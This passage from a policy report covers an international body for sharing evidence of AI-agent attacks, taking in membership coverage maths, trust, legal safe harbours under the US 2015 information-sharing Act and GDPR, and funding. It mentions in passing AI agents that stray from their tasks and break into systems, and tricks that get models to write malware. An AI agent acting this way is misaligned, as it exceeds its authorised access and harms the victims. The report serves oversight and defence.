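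Evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can notice dangerous behaviour before a model goes on sale, but they depend on companies for access, and companies may stop cooperating if an evaluator shares too much. An evaluator could safely describe the patterns it has seen and leave the developer to send the underlying records.

Reaching likely targets through response teams and ISACs works only if these partners have agreed in advance how quickly they will answer. Otherwise, evidence from a hospital, for example, may sit in an inbox while analysts examine everyone else's. Platforms such as Hugging Face should be full members because they are both targets and part of the infrastructure that agents use.

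### How much of the market is enough

Suppose an attacker uses three services, picking each at random in proportion to its market share, and the body's members hold a share *s* of the market. Each service then has a probability *s* of belonging to a member. At least two of the three must belong to members, because analysts with only one fragment have nothing to compare it with.

There are three ways for exactly two of the three services to belong to members, each with probability s²(1−s). The probability that all three belong to members is s³. So the chance that members hold at least two pieces is 3s²(1−s) + s³.

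| Members' share of the market | Chance that members hold at least two pieces | Chance that they hold all three | Chance of at least two if attackers pick members half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 16% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% | 35% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% | 43% |

If attackers chose at random, a founder could stop recruiting fairly early, perhaps after signing up a few very large companies. Raising the members' share from 40% to 50% adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of holding two pieces, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only about 8.

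But an attacker can also read the membership list and avoid members. If he picks members only half as often as their market share would suggest, a body with 90% of the market does worse than one with 50% does against random choices (last column). He can do better still if he needs only one leading model and can get everything else from non-members, because then only one member sees a piece and there is no second piece to compare it with. This is why a small cloud host that asks its customers few questions can matter more to the body than its sales suggest.

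Spreading the work over more services doesn't necessarily help the attacker. If the attacker picks five services at random and members hold half the market, the chance that at least two pieces reach members rises to 81%, although each piece is smaller and looks more innocent. Control incidents may be closer to this random case, because an agent that strays from its task usually has no reason to avoid the body's members.

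All of these figures are ceilings on detection, since members may not recognise a piece as worth sending.

Some practical evidence suggests that a broad membership adds information. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024, pools signs of online fraud from companies around the world. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that about 60% of the signals it shared were new to the organisations that received them. Fraud signals are much simpler than records of an agent's behaviour, so the figure may not apply to agents, but it suggests that even large companies miss a lot of what others see.

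### What makes people share

The argument for a small membership is trust. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, research consistently finds that trust among participants is one of the most important conditions for sharing threat information. They expect a selected group to produce better data, agree on terms more easily and have fewer free-riders (members who take information without giving any). Fees also affect free-riding.

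In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed members of the Swiss national ISAC, a voluntary network of senior security managers whom the government vets before admitting them. In late 2017, 262 of its 424 members responded. The survey measured how often members shared information and how often they commented on what others shared.

Members who trusted their colleagues' knowledge shared more often, but they were no more likely to comment. Those who expected help in return shared and commented more, while those who found sharing laborious did less of both, especially clearly for commenting. Length of membership in the network made no significant difference.

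The survey measured "trust" narrowly, by asking whether colleagues' knowledge was reliable and useful. Mermoud et al. also asked whether colleagues would take advantage of shared information, but dropped that item because it did not fit the rest of the scale statistically. The study therefore provides little evidence about fear of leaks, the usual reason for keeping a group small. It is better evidence for giving members something useful in return and making reports easy to send.

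The survey also relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour at one moment, so it cannot show that trust caused the sharing. Everyone had already passed a background check, so there was no unvetted group to compare them with. After a first contact online, Swiss members met face to face to discuss the details, which a body with members on several continents can't rely on.

### How the banks did it

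The financial industry has tried to combine a large membership with smaller groups whose members trust each other. FS-ISAC, the industry's ISAC, had about 7,000 members when American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing* described how hard it was for so many companies to share information effectively. Banks were forming subgroups of similar institutions, and the eight largest had reportedly formed their own.

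In October 2016 FS-ISAC set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC). It came out of a meeting that year involving the six biggest US banks and the custody banks, which look after securities for investors, according to Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016). FS-ISAC (2016) said FSARC's mission was to work with the government to identify and reduce cyber threats to the US financial system as a whole. FSARC was also supposed to help FS-ISAC's other members by sharing its results through FS-ISAC, according to SecurityWeek's *FS-ISAC Launches Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center*.

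Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest FSARC as a model for an inner tier of the ACE. They note that FSARC was small enough to work with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to disrupt attacks against banks.

FSARC was a membership tier of FS-ISAC until October 2020, when FS-ISAC spun it out as a separate organisation, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which covered energy as well as finance. In FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency* (2020), the chief executive called this a "U.S. specific" effort and said FS-ISAC would go on serving large and small institutions globally. FS-ISAC already had users in more than 70 countries. The announcement presents the split as a success, and it may have been one, but a founder should expect the same pressure to split, because an inner group that works closely with one government has less and less in common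 with a global membership.

FSARC also had a different job from the one the ACE's inner tier would have. An FS-ISAC vice president explained in Dark Reading's *New Financial System Analysis & Resilience Center Formed* that the larger FS-ISAC handled real-time threat intelligence, while the smaller FSARC analysed risks across the whole industry. The ACE's inner tier would need to exchange raw data in near real time, and FSARC's record does not show that a small group can do this.

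Finance is also not as far ahead as people often assume. *Cooperation amidst competition* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) draws on interviews with people closely involved in the industry's work with the US government. It concludes that "considerable gaps remain", although it notes that others commonly see the sector as a model.

### Which countries

A founder could admit organisations from like-minded states only, admit them from every state, or divide the membership into two rings with different access.

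A group of like-minded countries would be the easiest to start, since their governments already exchange intelligence and their companies often work under similar laws. But attackers would then know to use services in countries outside the group. Admitting every country and giving all members full access would solve that problem, but companies would then share only what they were willing to let any government read, which might be very little.

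Two rings of members avoid the worst problems of both a small and a large membership, provided that the body sorts information by the damage a leak would do. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes such a scheme for the British and American government institutes that test AI, which belong to an international network of similar institutes. She sorts information by whether it contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. Definitions of AI incidents raise few of these concerns, so the institutes should share them with the whole network. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies belong in the most restricted category, because they could reveal weaknesses that help a thief steal a model. The institutes could share less detailed versions more widely.

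Thurnherr calls her framework provisional, and it deals with governments rather than companies, but its sorting still suits a threat-sharing body quite well. A description of how an agent moves through a hospital's network can go to everyone, while the prompts, customer records and detection methods behind it stay in the inner ring.

### Whether to admit Chinese members

The best argument for admitting Chinese developers is that the body would cover more of the market. If they held a fifth of the relevant market, a body without them could cover at most 80% of it, and attackers would soon learn which developers were outside it. Control incidents strengthen the argument, since no hostile state is behind them and an agent can stray into either country's systems. *Information sharing as a critical best practice*, a study of cyber peace, adds the diplomatic argument that states can use information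 sharing as a confidence-building measure.

One argument against admitting Chinese companies is that alerts could reach an attack's sponsors. If Anthropic was right that the Chinese state sponsored the GTG-1002 campaign, an alert to Chinese members might have shown that sponsor how the attackers were detected. American companies would also worry that incident records could help a competitor copy or steal their models. Chinese companies have a similar reason to distrust a body that works with US agencies.

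Past talks between the United States and China also give little reason to expect quick trust. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Washington's interest then faded until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026.

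In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next meeting was due by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington refers to "SI incidents" and Beijing to "AI incidents". The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

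The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the talks had begun and the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as in development on 12 November.

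Even a working channel would not replace Chinese membership, because it would carry only incidents that somebody has already recognised. SAFE has the same limitation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. He thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

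On balance, the body should admit Chinese companies to the outer ring on the same terms as everyone else. They would receive alerts and report control incidents and near misses, but would not see the raw data. Chinese intelligence agencies should stay outside for the same reason the NSA should. The most serious incidents can go through the government channel once it works. If the US or Chinese government forbids Chinese companies from joining, the body should still accept their reports and warn them when they are victims, since neither requires membership.

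### Model rules

A founder could start from the rules below. The deadlines are rough guesses that a pilot should test.

1. Any organisation in any country may apply if it provides models, rents out computing, hosts AI software, runs agents on a large scale or tests them.
2. An applicant names a person who can answer urgent messages at any hour, shows that it keeps usable records, and passes a security check. It discloses its owners and any government that can demand its data.
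3. Existing members may give evidence about an applicant, but they may not veto a competitor.
4. A small provider may ask the body to keep its membership confidential, so that attackers can't easily avoid it.
5. Anybody may report an incident, and the body warns every victim it can identify, whether or not the victim is a member.
6. Outer-ring members receive alerts and report their own control incidents and near misses.
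7. Inner-ring members send raw data to the body's analysts, who tell them about matches. No member may search another member's records.
8. Companies qualify for the inner ring by what they can see. A small host that attackers favour may therefore qualify before a large software company.
9. The analysts send the outer ring a usable version of each inner-ring alert within 24 hours, or sooner if an attack is under way. They record their reasons for any delay.
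10. Response teams, ISACs, evaluators and government agencies join as partners. They may send information and receive alerts, but they have no access to raw data.
11. If the body suspects a leak, it may suspend a member's access immediately. An independent panel then hears the case within 30 days.
12. The panel may expel a member for leaking information, using another member's report to win customers, deliberately hiding an incident or tipping off an attacker. It may not expel anyone for having an incident and reporting it honestly.
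13. An expelled member deletes what it has received and stays bound by confidentiality. It may reapply after a year.

Rule 7 matters most for trust. If one member leaks, or a government seizes its files, only that member's own records and the matches it has received are exposed. Members therefore have to trust the analysts, but they don't have to trust every company in the ring with their customers' conversations.

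Expulsion should be rare, because the body also loses the expelled company's evidence. Suppose members hold 80% of the market and the panel expels a company with 10%. If an attack uses three services at random, the chance that the body has evidence from at least two of them falls from 90% to 78%. Attackers also gain a large provider outside the body. For most offences short of deliberate betrayal, the panel should move the company to the outer ring, where it still has to report its own incidents.

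## Legal protection for members that share

The inner ring depends on companies sending raw records to the body's analysts, but a company's lawyers can block this because saying nothing is usually safer for the company unless a law requires a report. Suppose a model provider finds that a customer has used its model to break into a hospital, and its security team wants to send the chat log to the body. The provider's lawyers worry that the hospital will use the report to argue that the provider knew about the attack and acted too slowly. A regulator might read the report and open an investigation. Sharing it with competitors could look like collusion, especially if they all then cut off the same customer. The log is also a private conversation that may include other people's details, and sending it abroad may break data protection law.

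SAFE's draft doesn't offer a safe harbour, which is a legal rule that shields an organisation from liability for information it shares under set conditions. The best-known example of such a rule is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often call the Act CISA, which is also the abbreviation for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Gary Peters has accused the Act's main opponent of confusing the two.

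### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that wants the Act's protection has to go through four steps.

1. It monitors its own systems for security purposes. CNA notes that some of this monitoring might otherwise break US rules on wiretapping or surveillance.
2. It checks that what it found is a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Under the U.S. Code (2024), indicators include information needed to identify hostile reconnaissance, or a method of defeating a security control.
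3. It removes personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.
4. It shares the rest, for a security purpose, with the federal government or with other organisations, including competitors.

If the company has followed these steps, nobody can successfully sue it in the US over the monitoring or the sharing. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists further protections: sharing doesn't break antitrust (competition) law, the public can't get the information through freedom of information requests, and the company keeps its trade secrets and legal privilege. The Act also limits how regulators can use the information (Mayer Brown, 2025). It overrides conflicting state laws too, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls critical to reassuring companies about lawsuits. In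 return, federal agencies must share their own threat information promptly, according to Lawfare.

The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself. If OpenAI had sent its agents' transcripts to Hugging Face under the Act, Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in, though not over the transfer. The Act protects companies whose own agents caused the harm much less than it protects companies reporting someone else's attack.

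### Whether the Act covers AI agents

The Act doesn't specifically address AI. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data, for example by exposing, altering or blocking access to the data. The definition doesn't require a human attacker. But it excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, and misuse of a chatbot can look like one of these.

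The table applies this wording to information the body would want. A court could read it differently.

| Information | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of an agent's break-in | Yes | The access was unauthorised, whoever or whatever was behind it |
| Training data that an intruder altered | Yes | The intruder damaged the integrity of stored information |
| Poisoned web pages that a developer collected for training | Unclear | Nobody broke in |
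| A trick that gets a model to write malware | Usually | It defeats a security control |
| Mass questioning of a model in order to copy it (distillation) | Unclear | It may only break the terms of service |
| Why an agent strayed: its task, the test's design, the supervision | Mostly not | Defenders can identify the threat without it |
| A faintly odd request that looks innocent by itself | Unclear | Nobody knows yet whether there is a threat |

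The last two rows are a problem for the body because it needs both kinds of information. Reports on control incidents are valuable mainly for their explanations of why agents strayed, and analysts need the faintly odd requests to piece together an attack like the one on the hospital. The company can't easily solve this by sending everything. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) warns that broad government collection of data crossing private networks probably wouldn't meet all the Act's conditions. A private body collecting whole streams of chat logs could run into similar trouble, because most of the data would be unrelated to any threat.

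Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that it should add terms such as distillation attacks. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, are more worried. Several consider insufficient data sharing a key challenge, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

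A provision in the House's defence bill would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, it also deals with AI that companies use for cybersecurity. That would help a company that uses AI tools to look for intruders, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a company explaining why its own agent broke into a system.

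### A law that keeps running out

The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November as part of the law that ended a government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for three days, until President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026.

Lawyers describe the February extension differently. Wiley calls it retroactive to September 2025, while Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* says it changed only the end date. Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, treats both gaps as periods without protection. It is therefore unclear whether a company that shared records in October 2025 is protected.

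As of 3 December 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire eight days later. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that day that Congress had not agreed on a new funding law. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* says another stopgap "appears inevitable". Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has sent Congress requests for one lasting until 31 March. Neither CBS News nor Akin mentions the Act. The last three funding laws to set a new deadline each extended the Act, so a fourth extension is likely, but not certain enough for founders to plan on.

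A longer renewal has support from both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked it because he wants a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The defence bill is stuck too, because the Senate did not get enough votes in July to start debating its version. Democrats take over the Senate on 3 January 2027, so Paul will lose the chair. Roll Call suggested before the election that a Democratic majority could negotiate a renewal updated for AI.

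### Protection for conversations

The Act protects defined pieces of technical information but gives much less protection to frank discussions among executives about what went wrong. US companies used to rely on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) for those discussions, because it let them talk to each other and the government without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it in 2025.

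The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in mid-2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council: for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that fit no traditional sector, and for regions. AI companies could plausibly belong to the third kind. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the homeland security secretary can extend.

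ANCHOR-CI's founding document omits CIPAC's liability protections, which companies valued more than any other feature, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC's security chief says the government has to deal with the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. He represents firms that would benefit from such protections, but the omission still means a founder can't assume that a seat on a government council protects what members say there.

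The White House may still act. At its meeting on 12 November 2026, the AI task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. The government's statement does not mention such protection for AI developers, so the idea would help a hospital that reports a break-in more than the company whose AI agent broke in.

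Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a House bill, introduced in November, under which a board inside CISA would investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. This might make companies more willing to talk to investigators after an incident, but a threat-sharing body needs their evidence much earlier.

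### The position in Europe

The EU has no equivalent of the 2015 Act. Its network security directive, NIS2, requires member states to let organisations exchange threat information voluntarily, including, where relevant, organisations outside the directive's scope. But it doesn't give them general immunity from lawsuits over what they exchange. Under the directive, notifying the authorities of an incident doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, but this protection doesn't cover a company that sends a chat log to a private body.

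The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside NIS2. A company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh, and the regulation's preamble lists network security as one. The company must still use only the data it needs. Health data and data about criminal offences face stricter rules, and a log of an attack on a hospital may contain both. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

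The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the EU. A company can send it if the EU has judged the destination's protection adequate, if the recipient signs approved contract terms, or under a few narrow exceptions. EU competition law has no blanket exemption for threat data either, but it mainly targets price-fixing, which is very different from exchanging technical evidence of an attack.

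### Following one chat log

Suppose the hospital is in Lyon and a US provider holds the log. The user pasted in the hospital's server addresses, asked the model to fix code for getting past a login page, and later pasted in two patients' records for it to sort. The log also includes his email address and complaints about his landlord.

Under US law, the provider may look for such activity on its own systems. The code and the server addresses probably count as indicators, but the complaints about the landlord don't. The provider must also remove the patients' names before sharing, because the analysts don't need them to recognise the attack. If the Act has lapsed by then, the provider loses this protection and must follow ordinary communications privacy law, which restricts when a service may disclose users' messages.

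Protection also depends on who receives the log. The Act doesn't protect sharing with a foreign power, which under US surveillance law can include an organisation that a foreign government directs and controls. Sharing with an independent non-profit abroad should therefore be protected, but sharing with a body that answers to a foreign ministry might not be.

The GDPR applies to the log if the provider's European subsidiary runs the account, and usually if the user is in the EU. If neither is true, the log may fall outside the regulation while the provider holds it, even though the victims are French. The regulation would apply once analysts based in the EU received the log. If it applies from the start and the analysts work outside the EU, the provider also needs legal grounds for the transfer.

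Most of this becomes easier if the provider edits the log before sharing it. It can send the code, the server addresses, the times and the order of the agent's steps. It can also send a scrambled version of the email address, which lets other providers check for a match without reading the address. EU law may still treat the scrambled version as personal data. The analysts lose some context, but they can ask for more if they find a match.

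US antitrust protection covers the exchange of evidence, but an agreement among competitors to shut out a customer looks more like a boycott. The ACE's plan for companies to close an attacker's accounts together therefore needs care. The body should send each company the evidence, tell it when the others plan to act, and let it decide for itself whether to close the accounts.

Finally, the body warns the hospital. The warning may start a reporting deadline, because NIS2 requires organisations it covers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The hospital may also sue the provider for failing to stop the attack. A French court could hear such a claim, and the US Act wouldn't bind that court.

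### Whether shields make companies share more

Legal protection may not lead companies to share more. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, interviewed 16 security practitioners and experts and found no evidence that the Act had increased sharing. Several interviewees said its legal protection had not changed how risky sharing seemed. Companies also feared bad publicity and attackers learning about their weaknesses, neither of which the Act could prevent. Some had become reluctant to share with any US agency after Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance. Companies subject to European rules tended to assume that sharing with the US government would violate the GDPR.

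Sixteen interviews can't measure how much information was shared, and Sedenberg and Dempsey thought it might be too early to call the Act a failure. Wiley argues that organisations have shared more over the past decade, often relying on the Act, and credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against US telecoms networks. But sharing might have grown without the Act, and law firms such as Wiley advise the companies that want it renewed.

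The Act's lapses are a rough test of how much sharing depends on legal protection. Sharing does not seem to have fallen by anything close to the 80% that, according to an estimate repeated in BISI's *Expiry of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Law (CISA)*, it could fall after the Act first expired. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged the effect of the 2025 lapse to be limited, and Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change". His organisation depends on sharing, so he had reason to report any damage he saw. Still, the longer lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act.

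Daniel added that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from expanding. This matters more to a founder than his main point, because a new body has to get lawyers' approval from scratch. Established groups already had contracts and habits, and their lawyers had approved the arrangement years earlier. After the first lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine's *cybersecurity information sharing act expires* (2025) advised companies to re-examine their sharing arrangements immediately. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that, according to industry groups, even Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would be at risk without the Act.

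AI records are also more sensitive than the data most of Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees were used to sharing. A chat log can reveal far more about a customer than an internet address or a file's fingerprint. Legal protection probably matters more for such records, but removing a reason to refuse doesn't give members a reason to share. The Swiss survey suggests that receiving useful information in return is a good one.

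### The minimum before members join

A founder can open the body without a new law if it starts with edited records. Before the first company joins, it needs the following:

1. **A membership contract.** Members agree not to sue each other over sharing in good faith. The contract can't stop a victim who isn't a member from suing.
2. **A suitable legal form.** The body stays independent enough of foreign governments for US members to keep the Act's protection. A treaty could give the body immunities of its own, but they wouldn't automatically cover the companies.
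3. **A list of approved records.** Members' lawyers agree in advance what engineers may send without asking, and what they must remove first.
4. **Competition rules.** Members don't discuss prices, customers' business or product plans, and each decides alone whether to close an account.
5. **A European data plan.** The body has some analysts in the EU, approved contract terms for transfers, a date for deleting records, and a written opinion from at least one data protection authority.
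6. **A lapse clause.** If the Act expires, US members keep sending technical clues that contain no personal data, and stop sending chat logs until their lawyers approve them again.

Members should not share raw chat logs or full accounts of why an agent strayed until they have stronger legal protection. In the US, they need a multi-year renewal that lists control incidents and near misses as information companies may share. In Europe, they need at least joint guidance from the data protection authorities on what a provider may send. Without these protections, the inner ring's analysts would have to work from edited records and would miss some of the connections the ring exists to find.

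## How to pay for it

Engineers and lawyers spend time editing a chat log before a company shares it, and other organisations get most of the benefit. So even a company with full legal protection has a financial reason to send the body very little.

### Why companies spend too little on sharing

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year preparing its signals for the body, and they are worth $60,000 to each of the 50 members, including the company. The group gains $3 million, three times the cost. But the company gets back only $60,000, so it would be $940,000 better off not sharing them.

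If all 50 members did this work, each would spend $1 million and receive signals worth $3 million. A member that stopped while the others continued would do better, because it would spend nothing and still receive signals worth $2.94 million. If enough members reason this way, there will soon be no signals to share.

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled firms that share security information and found that each can reach the same level of security for less money. But without some incentive to share, each firm tries to rely on the others' spending, and they all invest too little. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to large firms and to firms with similar products. The biggest AI companies sell similar products, so rivalry alone needn't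 stop them from sharing.

Neither model measures what real firms do. The problem would also be harder for the body, because much of the benefit would go to hospitals and other non-members.

The table shows what one member gains in a year under different rules, if the other 49 all share.

| Rule | Member prepares signals | Member sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 million | $2.94 million |
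| Reciprocity: only contributors receive signals | $2.00 million | $0 |
| Each member pays $20,000 towards the body's office | $1.98 million | $2.92 million |
| Each member pays $1 million into a pot that repays contributors' costs | $2.00 million | $1.94 million |
| A government pays 95% of the cost of preparing signals | $2.95 million | $2.94 million |

Reciprocity, which requires members to contribute in order to receive, looks like the cheapest fix, but it is hard to start. A member gains from contributing only once 17 members are contributing, because the signals of 16 are worth $960,000 to it and preparing its own costs $1 million. A founder could address this by asking companies to sign commitments that take effect only when 17 have signed. Members would also be tempted to send worthless signals to keep their access, and a strict version would deny warnings to a hospital that has nothing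 to offer. The body should therefore require contributions for access to detailed analysis but not for warnings.

Ordinary membership fees pay for the body's office but don't encourage members to share intelligence. A member owes the same fee whether or not it shares, so it still saves money by sending nothing. Fees change members' behaviour only if the body passes the money on to those that collect and share intelligence, and it then has to check that they aren't inflating their costs.

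A subsidy would have to cover more than 94% of the cost to work by itself, since the company's own benefit covers only 6%. Public money would probably achieve more if it paid for software that removes personal details automatically, because this would cut the cost for every member. In the Swiss survey described earlier, members who found sharing laborious shared less.

Real members also differ in how much they gain. In *From invisible protection to shared responsibility* (Ciobanu, 2026), an article on online fraud, Trace Fooshée, an adviser at the consultancy Datos Insights, says that phone networks, social media platforms and technology companies hold most of the signals that would help predict a scam but very rarely have to compensate the victims. Banks often do have to compensate them, he says, but see only the last step of the scam. A model provider is in much the same position as a social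 media platform, because it may hold the best evidence of an attack on a hospital and lose nothing if the attack succeeds.

### How the Global Signal Exchange pays its way

Mittelsteadt and colleagues based the ACE on the Global Signal Exchange (GSE), which pools signs of online fraud such as suspicious web addresses and email details. The GSE's funding combines fees, donations and in-kind support.

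Google launched the GSE in October 2024 with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) and the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit in Oxford. Storey and Zebarjadi (2024), in *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud*, announced that Google, their employer, was giving the two partners "new funding", but did not state the amount. The platform runs on Google Cloud and uses Google's AI tools to match signals. In return, Google received data from the platform. During the pilot, it took in 1 million scam signals and shared more than 100,000 web addresses of bad merchants.

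The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) is a British non-profit that belongs to Oxford Information Labs, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Craig Newmark backs Global Signal Exchange anti-fraud push* (2026). The GSE's website lists three leaders who also hold senior posts at both Oxford Information Labs and the DNS Research Federation. A small group like this can set up a body quickly, but a body that holds users' conversations would need more independent oversight.

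Oxford Information Labs' *Terms & Conditions for Data Sharing and Use* (2025) divides users into academic, public-safety and commercial groups. Public-safety users must have a legal duty to protect the public and to detect or prevent crime. Individual contracts set the fees, which subscribers pay in advance and normally can't get back. Each contributor agrees with Oxford Information Labs whether commercial users must pay for its data. If they must, the contributor can invoice Oxford Information Labs. The GSE can therefore pay companies for supplying signals, much like the pot in the table, but the agreed charge may differ from what the signals cost to prepare.

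The GSE has no general reciprocity rule. Subscribers don't have to contribute data, and contributors don't have to supply any particular amount. At the launch, GASA spoke only of encouraging participants to add their own data.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that national police forces get free services while most other users pay. They praise the fee model as sustainable and easy to expand, but warn that charging for information limits how well a body can protect the public.

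The finances of the Global Signal Exchange (GSE) give a reason to doubt that members' fees would cover the costs. In December 2025 the GSE won the backing of Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-ads site Craigslist. The Global Signal Exchange (2025) didn't give the amount, but said the gift would help the exchange move towards "a sustainable footing by 2027". Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had already joined when the gift was announced, along with dozens of other brands, so the GSE apparently couldn't rely on fees to cover its costs even with four of the world's richest companies as members.

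Newmark's money would also widen access for smaller domain registrars and hosting companies, local advertising platforms and frontline police units. Many of them lack the tools or staff to track scams, though criminals often exploit their services. A body for AI agents would face the same problem with small cloud hosts, whose evidence it would especially need.

The GSE has grown quickly, but its signal count is a poor guide to how much fraud it prevents. It had 40 million signals at launch, more than 350 million by August 2025 (North East Connected, *Seven in 10 UK adults report suspicious activity on their phones*, 2025), and more than 700 million by December. The DNS Research Federation's platform already held the first 40 million before the GSE opened, and a single gang can register thousands of web addresses.

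The share of signals that are new to recipients (about 60%, as noted earlier) is a better measure. But this figure also comes from the GSE, and a new signal isn't necessarily useful. SecurityBrief UK doesn't report how many signals led a company to close an account or take down a website.

Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied 37 platforms and identified the GSE as a model for sharing across industries, according to *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model* (Tarre, 2026). The exchange is still expanding. It has combined its data with that of XConnect, a phone-number intelligence firm, according to Disrupts' *XConnect and GSE unite telecoms and internet fraud signals*.

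The GSE shows that rivals will help pay for a global body. It is less useful for predicting costs, because a company can share a web address almost for free but has to edit a chat log first and may need a lawyer.

### How power companies share the cost of monitoring

CRISP, a programme that collects network data from North American power companies, handles data closer to the kind the body would need. Government and industry share its costs. The US Department of Energy helped develop the technology, and one of its national laboratories analyses the data. Participating utilities pay much of the running cost through the electricity industry's ISAC.

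Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to study whether CRISP's cost-sharing agreements would work for AI agents, though they don't say how the bill is split. A sensible version would divide it by who benefits:

- Each member pays for the sensors on its own systems, since it controls how expensive they are.
- Members share the cost of the central analysis according to their size.
- Governments pay for research and for warnings to non-members, because no company earns much from either.

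The comparison with utilities is imperfect because they can often recover security spending through the prices that regulators let them charge, while a small cloud host competing on price can't. Such a host may need free sensors or a grant to install them.

### Six sources of money

| Source | Who gains influence | Who may stay out | How quickly the money can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member fees | The largest payers | Organisations that can't afford the fee | At the next renewal, often within a year |
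| In-kind contributions | The company that supplies the computing or staff | Members that won't put data on a rival's machines | When the agreement ends |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | Companies that distrust a particular donor | When a grant ends |
| Government grants | The government that pays | Foreign companies that distrust it | At the next budget, or sooner |
| Pooled fund of several states | The states that pay, especially the largest | Companies from rival states | Gradually, as individual states leave |
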